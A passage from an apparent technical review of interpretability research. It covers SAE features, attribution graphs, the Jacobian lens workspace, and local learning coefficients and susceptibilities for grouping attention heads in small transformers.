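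A list of active features may also leave out how the features belong together. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same numbers, so a list that records only which numbers are present cannot distinguish them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks store pairs of a content and a role, such as "7 in third place". They combine the two vectors of each pair by multiplication and add up the results:

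$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for the content and $r_i$ the vector for its role. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, they replaced the real hidden state with an approximation of this form, and the output was right 99.97% of the time. The approximation was looser for the language models they studied, where it explained over 60% of the variance in the activation at the end of a simple sentence. They could also construct a working SAE from the same fitted structure, with performance comparable to a standard one. SAE features and the larger role structure may therefore be two descriptions of the same activations, though Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles by hand and used sentences with a fixed pattern.

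### From features to circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how features affect one another, which clusters do not show. They trained SAEs throughout a model and used the gradient of a chosen score to estimate each feature's effect on it, as in edge attribution patching. They then built a circuit from the features and connections with the largest effects. The circuit also has separate nodes for the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

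"Sparse Feature Circuits" applies its method to a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, that identified people's professions from short biographies. In the training data every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A researcher read the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed to concern gender, which raised accuracy on balanced data from about 62% to about 88%. The ablated group is a good example of a functional unit that supports prediction and control, but a person decided which features belonged to it. A separate, automatic pipeline clustered inputs and produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance.

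An SAE says nothing about how an MLP turns its input features into output features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a network to do that part. A transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts its output through a large, sparsely active layer. Along the direct path through the residual stream, feature $i$ of an earlier transcoder contributes

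$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$ of a later one, where $z_i(x)$ is the earlier feature's strength, $d_i$ the direction it writes and $e_j$ the direction the later feature reads. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The other factor comes from the weights of the transcoders, so a researcher can inspect a connection without choosing a prompt first. Transcoders thus fill part of the gap that SAEs leave, although they describe a substitute for the MLP and not its own weights.

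### One attribution graph, step by step

Researchers at Anthropic combined these ideas in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied them to a production model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their attribution graphs show which features led to a model's output on one prompt. The best-known example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

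1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Hold the attention patterns at their values from this run, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. With these corrections, the substitute reproduces the model's output on this prompt exactly.
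3. Calculate the connections. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. Prune the graph by discarding the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output. In *Circuit Tracing* this typically removed about nine nodes in ten while losing around a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Read texts on which each remaining feature is active, and give it a name.
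6. Put features that seem to play the same role into a supernode, such as "Texas", "say a capital" or "say Austin", and add up their connections.
7. Test the account in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

Once the transcoder exists, steps 2 and 3 can be computed with the formulas. Steps 5 and 6 depend on a person, who also picks the prompt, the pruning threshold and the strength of the intervention.

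Grouping features differently can change how the model appears to reach its answer, even when the features and their connections stay the same. In a made-up version of the graph, a "say Austin" feature receives a total input of 5.0. Three "Texas" features contribute 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, two "say a capital" features contribute 1.0 and 0.6, a "Dallas" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 0.4. The Texas supernode therefore supplies 2.5 and the direct route from Dallas supplies 0.5, which looks like two-step reasoning from the city to the state to the capital. If the Texas feature that contributes 0.8 is active on the names of Texan cities, a researcher could reasonably group it with Dallas instead. Texas then supplies 1.7 and Dallas 1.3, and the model seems to rely heavily on a shortcut that links the two cities directly.

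Step 7 tests the grouping, which would otherwise be a matter of taste, by intervening on the features jointly and checking for a predicted answer. Getting "Sacramento" requires the Texas features to act together as the state whose capital the model looks up, and a badly chosen group might produce no particular answer. Passing does not show that the supernode has the right boundaries, since a group with one feature too many or too few might also pass. An attribution graph also describes a single prompt and takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

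### A workspace found across a whole model

Supernodes usually contain a handful of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger structure in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a language model uses one small part of its activations both to report on a concept and to reason with it silently, while routine processing runs largely without that part.

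The method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. It measures how the change affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. In the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any position. Sparse combinations of the token directions make up what the paper calls the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

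The main test swaps one concept for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to "6". In 50 such two-step prompts, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This counts against the possibility that the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8".

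Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space was special or whether any representation of the concept would have the same effect. They extracted concept directions with other methods, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. Finally, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

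| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Swapping only the part inside | 59% | 61% |
| Swapping only the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success in the naming task means the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and success in the two-step task means the matching answer came first. A small part of the representation produced most of the effect, and most of the remainder's effect also passed through that part.

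The tasks a swap left unchanged matter as much as those it changed. Given a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in a broad band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its working. The claim therefore goes well beyond coarseness, because it predicts which tasks a swap will affect.

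The workspace is spread over the same neurons that do everything else, so it is not a set of components in the way an induction circuit is, but it depends on some components more than others. The researchers scored attention heads by how strongly and faithfully they copied J-space directions between positions, then ablated the top 1% in the middle layers. The model's rate of reporting a concept inserted into its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Ablating the same number of random heads from those layers caused no such fall. Ablating the top-scoring heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

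A small fraction of SAE features pointed along the J-space, and in some layers the next MLP amplified the best-aligned ones even more strongly than it amplified the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens, which has only one direction per token, is an approximation. So the dictionary contained features of the workspace but didn't show that they belonged together.

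Part of the evidence may reflect the lens itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the length of the lens's response to a direction $v$ is a product of three quantities,

$$\lVert J v\rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the effects agree across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. If a direction pushes the final stream one way in half of all contexts and equally hard the opposite way in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens misses the direction, even if the model uses it heavily. The averaging favours directions with steady, widely consistent effects, so it is less surprising that the J-space has such effects. This weakens the structural evidence more than it weakens the evidence from the swaps, which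 could have failed. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the result is a workspace.

Anthropic also published outside opinions in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results overwhelming but was less sure of the detailed claims about its structure. In some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the control that succeeded on Claude was not always decisive on Qwen. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

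### What a loss-based method would have to find

Given these results, a method based on the loss landscape or training history must do more than produce groups larger than a feature to be an advance. Feature-based work has already found such groups and supported them with causal evidence. Researchers also found the workspace, a very large unit, without measuring how the loss responds to the weights. The J-lens does use derivatives, but of the model's output with respect to its activations.

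A researcher would need more than one dictionary to show that SAEs lack some unit altogether. If 35% of features can be unique to one SAE among nine, a feature missing from one SAE may well appear in another. A convincing comparison would use SAEs of several sizes and seeds trained on the same model, allow for subspaces as well as single directions, and include transcoders. One loss-based method finds clusters that match SAE features in small models, but these matches are not evidence that SAEs lack a unit.

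A loss-based method is more likely to improve how features are grouped. Supernodes depend on a person's interpretation of the features, and clusters of features that are active together may share only a topic. A loss-based method could improve on both if it assigned features to groups by a rule fixed beforehand, produced much the same groups on a second run, and found no such groups in an untrained network. The groups would then have to do as well under intervention as the workspace did. The tests would need a predicted answer for each swap, tasks that the intervention should leave intact, and a comparison with random groups of equal size.

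The heads that relay the J-space would make a good test case, since they are ordinary components and ablating them has a specific effect. A method that grouped them together without using the lens would have recovered a known structure independently. Training history could reveal more about this structure. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace already present in a model trained only to predict text, but they do not know when during that training it emerged, whether it emerged suddenly, or whether small models have one. Researchers can also follow SAE features through training, so a developmental method would have to do more than date the structure. It would have to identify the parts that formed together and show that they work together.

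## Measuring how tightly the loss constrains each component

With singular learning theory, researchers can study a network's weights without first training a dictionary of features. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give exactly the same predictions. For example, an attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, so doubling every number in the value matrix and halving every number in the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged.

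The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom a trained network has. Researchers can estimate it for one component at a time and track it through training. Much of this work comes from the research organisation Timaeus, which calls its approach developmental interpretability, meaning the study of a network through how it forms. Barez and colleagues list this approach among six research orientations in the field. Researchers hope that components with different jobs will have different LLC curves, so that they can group components before working out what each one does.

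### What the LLC measures

Take a trained network and consider every nearby setting of the weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the trained network's loss. These settings fill a region with some volume $V(\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon$ gets small, the volume shrinks according to

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter much less. A low LLC means the region shrinks slowly, so the weights can change more without raising the loss much.

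Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its excess loss is $u^2+v^2$. The region where the excess loss is at most $\epsilon$ is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. With $d$ weights that each matter separately, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and the LLC is $d/2$. Classical statistics assumes that every model is like this, but the LLC of a neural network can be far lower.

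If the excess loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region where the excess loss is below $\epsilon$ is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and whose length does not depend on $\epsilon$. The LLC is therefore 1/2, although there are two weights.

A weight can also be partly free. If the loss rises as $u^4$, the weight can move by $\epsilon^{1/4}$ in either direction before the loss rises by more than $\epsilon$, and this adds 1/4 to the LLC. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a weight with loss $u^2$ can move by 0.01 and a weight with loss $u^4$ by 0.1. The contributions add when the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, so $u^2+v^4$ has an LLC of 3/4.

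The loss $u^2+v^4$ shows why curvature is not enough. The usual measure of curvature is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At the minimum, the second derivative in $v$ is zero, so the Hessian cannot distinguish $v$ from a weight that has no effect. Half the Hessian's rank is 1/2, which is only a lower bound on the true value.

The LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to pick out a setting of the weights whose excess loss is half as large, because halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a theorem about sending data. The sender first transmits a description of a model and then $n$ data points encoded with that model. The message is longer than the shortest possible one by about $\lambda \log n$. The proof assumes that the data points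 are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although treating each long chunk of training text as one data point makes it more reasonable.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample settings near the trained weights $w^*$ and see how much worse they are on average:

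$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ data points, and the average runs over settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The second term, the localisation term, makes settings far from $w^*$ unlikely. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to $w^*$.

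Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of data and take a small step downhill.
3. Pull the weights back toward $w^*$, more strongly the further away they are, and add random noise.
4. Record the loss, then repeat from step 2, usually in several independent chains.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the trained model's loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

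An example with one weight shows why this works. If the excess loss is $w^2$ and $\gamma$ is zero, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average excess loss equals this variance, and multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives the correct value, 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$ instead, the same calculation gives 1/4.

The localisation term changes the answer. If the excess loss is $aw^2$, the true LLC is 1/2 whatever the positive number $a$ is, but the estimate becomes

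$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma}.$$

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) set $n\beta$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 200. These values give an estimate of 0.48 for $a = 100$ but only 0.12 for $a = 1$, so a weight with a weak but real effect on the loss adds little to the estimate.

Wang and colleagues accept that their LLC estimates may be inaccurate but have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly. The formula shows that the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one head has ten independent weight directions with $a = 100$ and another has thirty with $a = 1$. The true LLCs are 5 and 15, but the estimates are about 4.8 and 3.5. Whether real attention heads differ in this way is unknown, but a ranking that stays the same when $\gamma$ changes would be stronger evidence than one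 measured at a single value of $\gamma$.

The theory also requires $w^*$ to be a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training almost certainly isn't one. The theorems that guarantee SGLD's accuracy need conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that don't all hold in practice. The estimates depend on $\beta$, although in principle they should not. They can be accurate in deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known, but the true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so the value of the estimates there depends on whether they lead to claims that other methods confirm.

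### A 3-million-parameter model and its five stages

Most of the work on single heads uses one small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, and it was trained on part of the Pile for about 50,000 steps. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided that training into five stages, which Wang and colleagues adopt.

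| Stage | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| LM1 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | Multigrams: common sequences, mostly of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | No major new structure, as training converges |

These stages are barely visible in the training loss, but they appear as plateaus and turning points in the LLC of the whole model. The LLC rises for most of training and falls during LM3, between about steps 6,500 and 8,500. A fall means that the weights have more freedom, so in that sense a network can become simpler as it learns.

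Hoogland and colleagues put the boundaries between stages at the turning points of measures such as the LLC, so the two coincide by definition. Their finding is that particular heads form within those stages, which researchers can confirm from the heads' attention patterns. Wang and colleagues also trained three more copies of the model from different seeds. In some runs the whole-model LLC never fell, yet every run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so previous-token heads can form without that fall. The LLCs of individual multigram heads were more consistent and began to fall after LM2 in every run.

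### The LLC of one head on one dataset

Wang and colleagues refined the LLC in two ways. They measure it for one attention head by holding every other weight fixed and letting SGLD move only that head's weights. They measure it for one kind of data by computing the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. They can also combine the two.

Measuring one head's LLC with all other weights fixed can miss another head's ability to compensate for it, much as ablating single heads can miss redundancy. In the example with loss $(u+v)^2$, suppose $u$ belongs to one head and $v$ to another. With $v$ fixed, the loss constrains $u$ completely, so the first head has an LLC of 1/2, and by the same argument so does the second. The two values sum to 1, but the pair together has an LLC of only 1/2, because a change in $v$ can cancel a change in $u$. Researchers can measure a group jointly, and Wang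 and colleagues did so for the two induction heads, but only to determine when they formed.

To test whether LLC curves separate heads by function, the researchers needed to know each head's function from other evidence. They mean-ablated each head, searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and sorted those predictions by pattern. From these results and the heads' attention patterns, they identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. The labels are rough because each head is labeled by the pattern that accounts for the largest share of its affected predictions, even if that share is only 30%.

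The LLC curves of the sixteen heads started out similar and then diverged. Within each layer, heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape, and clustering the curves recovered the types well. In the second layer, the two induction heads separated clearly from the six multigram heads. Among those six, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to end with a higher LLC. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing a bracket, had lower values. One would expect this if the LLC measures how much information a head's weights hold.

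Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because each layer contributes only eight curves, too few for the standard scores for judging clusters to work well. They then used the clusters from the original run to classify heads in the other three runs. This mostly worked, with exceptions such as a previous-token head that was assigned to the current-token group.

Ablation was a strong alternative to the LLC. Curves of how much the loss rose when each head was removed at each checkpoint also separated several of the head types. The LLC made one of the induction heads and the current-token head easier to pick out, while ablation was better at showing that one multigram head in the first layer had behaved unusually for much of training. When ablation replaced each head's output with its output on another random input, the final ablation scores put the heads in nearly the same order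 as their final LLCs. Ablation also takes less compute. The trace of the Hessian, which summarizes total curvature, gave similar but noisier results. So the LLC curves carry information about function, but someone with ablation curves could have recovered much of the same grouping.

Changing the dataset distinguished the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer 1, heads 6 and 7, counting from zero). They ended training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted from this difference that 1:6 handles repeated patterns that are common in code. Ablation supported the prediction: the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those whose predictions worsened most without 1:7. The LLC curves on code also suggested that 1:7 formed several thousand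 steps before 1:6, and ablating each head at successive checkpoints showed the same order.

### How the multigram circuit came to light

The model's most interesting structure connects the multigram heads in its two layers. A single head can handle a simple sequence, but some predictions may need a combination of heads from both layers. In "(see the notes (1996) and", for example, the first bracket is still open but the second has been closed. A head that only detected opening brackets could attend to the wrong one.

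Wang and colleagues suspected that any such cooperation would develop around LM3, because that is when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model.

1. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but cannot pass information between layers of heads.
2. They measured each head's LLC in the two-layer model again, using the one-layer model's predictions as the target in place of the real next tokens. This gives a rough measure of how much a head's weights hold about simple multigrams.
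3. During LM3 this value began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer, while it rose for the heads in the second layer.
4. They expected a fall in heads that had taken on new jobs, such as the previous-token heads. It was surprising in the first-layer multigram heads, which ablation had shown to be involved mainly in multigrams throughout training.
5. They proposed that these heads were losing some simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the multigram heads in the second layer.

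They then tested the proposal with methods that don't use the LLC. Mean-ablating head 0:7 at step 8,500 mostly harmed predictions of word fragments, such as those in "transformation" and "transactions". At the end of training, the same ablation harmed predictions of closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specializes in. Responsibility for other sequences also moved between layers. Head 0:0 handled "ago" in phrases like "one year ago" at step 8,500, but head 1:0 handled it by the end of training.

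The most direct test used path patching on made-up sentences with parentheses. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to head 1:5. With nested brackets, the ablation raised the loss starting at about the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles. With unnested brackets, it did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This contrast is good evidence because it shows both that the connection matters and for what kind of input.

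Wang and colleagues also calculated composition scores from the weights. These scores measure how strongly a later head's keys read from the part of the residual stream where an earlier head writes. During LM4, the scores between the multigram heads in the two layers rose together, while the scores between multigram heads and induction heads fell. They call the whole arrangement the multigram circuit. As far as they know, it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

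Wang and colleagues needed more than the LLC to find this circuit. They already suspected that heads in different layers cooperated, and they chose the one-layer comparison to look for that cooperation. The LLC curves led them to examine the first-layer multigram heads and a particular period of training, and they then used ablation, path patching and composition scores to establish what changed. The LLC was still useful because ablation had given them no reason to single out those heads. But a researcher who had inspected the most affected tokens at many checkpoints might have noticed the same change without measuring the geometry of the loss.

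The tests also support some parts of the claim better than others. Path patching examined only the connection to one second-layer head, 1:5, for one kind of pattern. The evidence that all eleven multigram heads belong to one circuit comes mostly from the composition scores, which show that heads could communicate but not that the model uses the connection. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of heads of the same size. They didn't train SAEs on the model, so there is no evidence that SAE features would have missed the circuit.

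### Transformers that sort lists

In a simpler case, researchers can compare the LLC with nearly everything a network does. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the model must attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written, and copy it. Researchers can read both operations from the weights by multiplying a head's matrices together to see which numbers attend to which and which numbers the head copies.

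The model learned to sort within a few hundred steps, and its LLC rose quickly. For a while both heads copied overlapping sets of numbers. Then each head came to copy separate ranges, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. The model also moved to this simpler solution when trained without weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero.

The outcome changed when the researchers removed many of the lists with wide gaps, which reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers in a sorted list from about 4.7 to about 2.2. The heads first split the numbers between them, then reorganised so that one copied every number and the other wrote a negative version of the same signal, which is called copy suppression. The final LLC was considerably lower than in the original model. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable, because each uses its own model's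 training data and the SGLD settings differ. However, the second model's weaker localisation term should have raised its estimate, so that setting is unlikely to explain the difference.

Mean-ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and made the model's predictions less certain. The head therefore makes the model a little more confident in answers that are already correct. Earlier work on GPT-2 found a copy-suppressing head that reduces overconfidence, so heads whose weights look alike can have different effects on the model's confidence.

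This study supports a link between the LLC and the way heads share work, but it also shows that the link can be loose. The LLC also fell slightly late in training in a model with only one head, where no sharing is possible. In a three-head model, one head switched to copy suppression around step 5,900 without any visible sign in the LLC, although the loss on lists with smaller gaps did fall. Urdshals and Urdshals found the stage in which the heads overlapped by looking at the heads' matrices, and would have missed it if they had placed stage boundaries only at the turning points of their measures.

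The developmental record was more useful for raising questions. One model developed vocabulary-splitting and then lost it, which led the researchers to ask how its data differed and then to vary the gaps between numbers. When the average gap was similar, low variation in the gaps left one head almost switched off, moderate variation produced copy suppression, and higher variation produced vocabulary-splitting. The main result held across seeds for the baseline model, but the researchers tried only three and did not check seeds systematically elsewhere.

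### Estimates on Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters

Both of these transformers are tiny, so it matters whether anyone can estimate the LLC at all in a larger model. Urdshals and colleagues did so for Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for independent confirmation of the estimates in compression. If the loss constrains the weights loosely, it should be possible to store each weight less precisely without much harm. A rough argument from the volume law gives the number of bits needed per weight as

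$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\epsilon$ the rise in loss one is willing to accept. For a given model, the bits needed should therefore grow in proportion to the LLC.

To test this, they rounded every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and found the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They repeated this at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer grids. Over long stretches of training the relation was nearly linear, with $R^2$ values of 0.98 or more, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. Other kinds of compression agreed less closely. When they replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. Removing random attention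 heads gave results too irregular to compare.

The straight lines relating the LLC to the required precision are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities tend to rise during a training run and so would correlate with almost anything else that rises. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting precision against the training step gave curves of much the same shape. A more demanding test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLCs, or find a checkpoint where the LLC falls and check whether the model becomes easier to compress.

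Another problem is that the estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. At their setting of $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models have an average loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one, which corresponds to giving the correct next token about one twenty-eighth of its former probability. SGLD therefore seems to sample models that predict text much worse than the original, which fits direct evidence from Pythia-1B that it leaves the region where a model's predictions stay the same. The estimate may still usefully describe the surrounding landscape, but it is hard to interpret as the exponent in the volume law, which describes what happens as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

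Computing time is less of an obstacle, since one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single H200, a high-end graphics processor. However, Urdshals and colleagues used different SGLD step sizes for different model sizes, and they recommend comparing values only within one model at fixed settings. They also measured each model as a whole, so their results don't show which heads belong together. The evidence that LLC curves can separate heads by function still comes from a model with only sixteen heads. In a larger model, a researcher would need to know how each head responds to many kinds of data. One practical way to find out is to measure susceptibilities, which describe how a component's measurements shift when the data change slightly.

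## Reading groups of heads from responses to shifts in the data

A susceptibility measures how much some quantity would change if the training data shifted slightly toward a particular example or dataset. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. In the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer whose LLC curves separated its 16 heads by type, they measured how each head responds to many small shifts in the data. Heads that respond alike may form a functional unit, much as biologists suspect that genes whose activity rises and falls in step work together.

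### How to measure one head's response to one token

Suppose the context $x$ is "the cat sat down, and later the cat" and the next token $y$ is "sat". We compute the response of a head $C$ to this example in four steps.

1. As for the LLC of a single head, use SGLD to sample settings of that head's weights alone.
2. At each sampled setting $w$, record how far the loss on ordinary text has risen above that of the trained model $w^*$. This is $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$.
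3. At the same setting, record the loss on the single token, $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$, and subtract $L(w)$.
4. Calculate how strongly the two quantities vary together across the samples, and reverse the sign:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big).$$

Suppose the sampling visits two settings, equally often. The overall loss is 0.1 above the trained model's in the first setting and 0.3 above it in the second. The loss on "sat" is 2.0 below the overall loss in the first setting but only 1.6 below it in the second, so it rises more than the overall loss does between the two settings. The overall loss and the difference between the loss on "sat" and the overall loss are both below their averages in the first setting and above them in the second, by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Their covariance is therefore 0.02, and the susceptibility is −0.02.

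A shift in the data only changes how likely each setting is, so a covariance measured on the original data can predict the response to new data. Replacing a fraction $h$ of the data with this example multiplies the probability of each setting by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h(\ell_{xy}-L)}$. With $n\beta = 30$ and $h = 0.01$, the first setting becomes about 1.13 times as likely as the second, and the average of $\phi_C$ falls from 0.2 to 0.194. Multiplying the susceptibility by $n\beta h$ gives the same change, −0.006, without retraining. Since $n\beta$ times the average of $\phi_C$ is the head's estimated LLC, the susceptibility roughly measures how fast that LLC would change as the data shift.

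Baker and colleagues read a negative susceptibility as expression. Changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make "sat" less likely, as expected if the head helps to predict it. They read a positive susceptibility as suppression, because the harmful changes make the token more likely, as if the head normally lowers its probability. Before further analysis, they subtract each head's average susceptibility over all sampled tokens, so both terms are relative to other tokens for the same head.

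The same token can have a positive or negative susceptibility, depending on its context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has a positive susceptibility for "to" in ordinary sentences and a negative one when "to" is part of a LaTeX command. Head 1:7 has positive susceptibilities for the slash in web addresses and negative ones for the slash in phrases like "saving/committing". The token susceptibilities are also consistent with those measured for whole datasets. A dataset's susceptibility should equal the average over its tokens times the share of new data in the mixture. With a share of 10%, plotting the token averages against the dataset susceptibilities should give a line of slope 10. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

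The words "expression" and "suppression" have less support. If a head expresses a token, removing the head should make that token less likely. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of zero ablation for two heads, on code and on mathematics problems, and found negligible correlations. They also found no consistent relation between susceptibilities and the direct effect of each head's weights on the logits. They take the low correlation with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information. They may be right, since SGLD makes small changes to a head while ablation deletes it. But both labels remain interpretations, because neither of these two more familiar measures confirms them.

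### A toy response matrix

To find groups of heads, Baker and colleagues put the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They call this a response matrix. Here is an invented response matrix with four heads.

| Token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ength" in "wavelength" (word ending) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| "sat" the second time (repeated sequence) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
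| "The" (word start) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| A space | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) breaks such a table into a sum of simpler patterns, called components, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance. Each component gives every row a score and every column a loading, and its contribution to an entry is the row's score times the column's loading.

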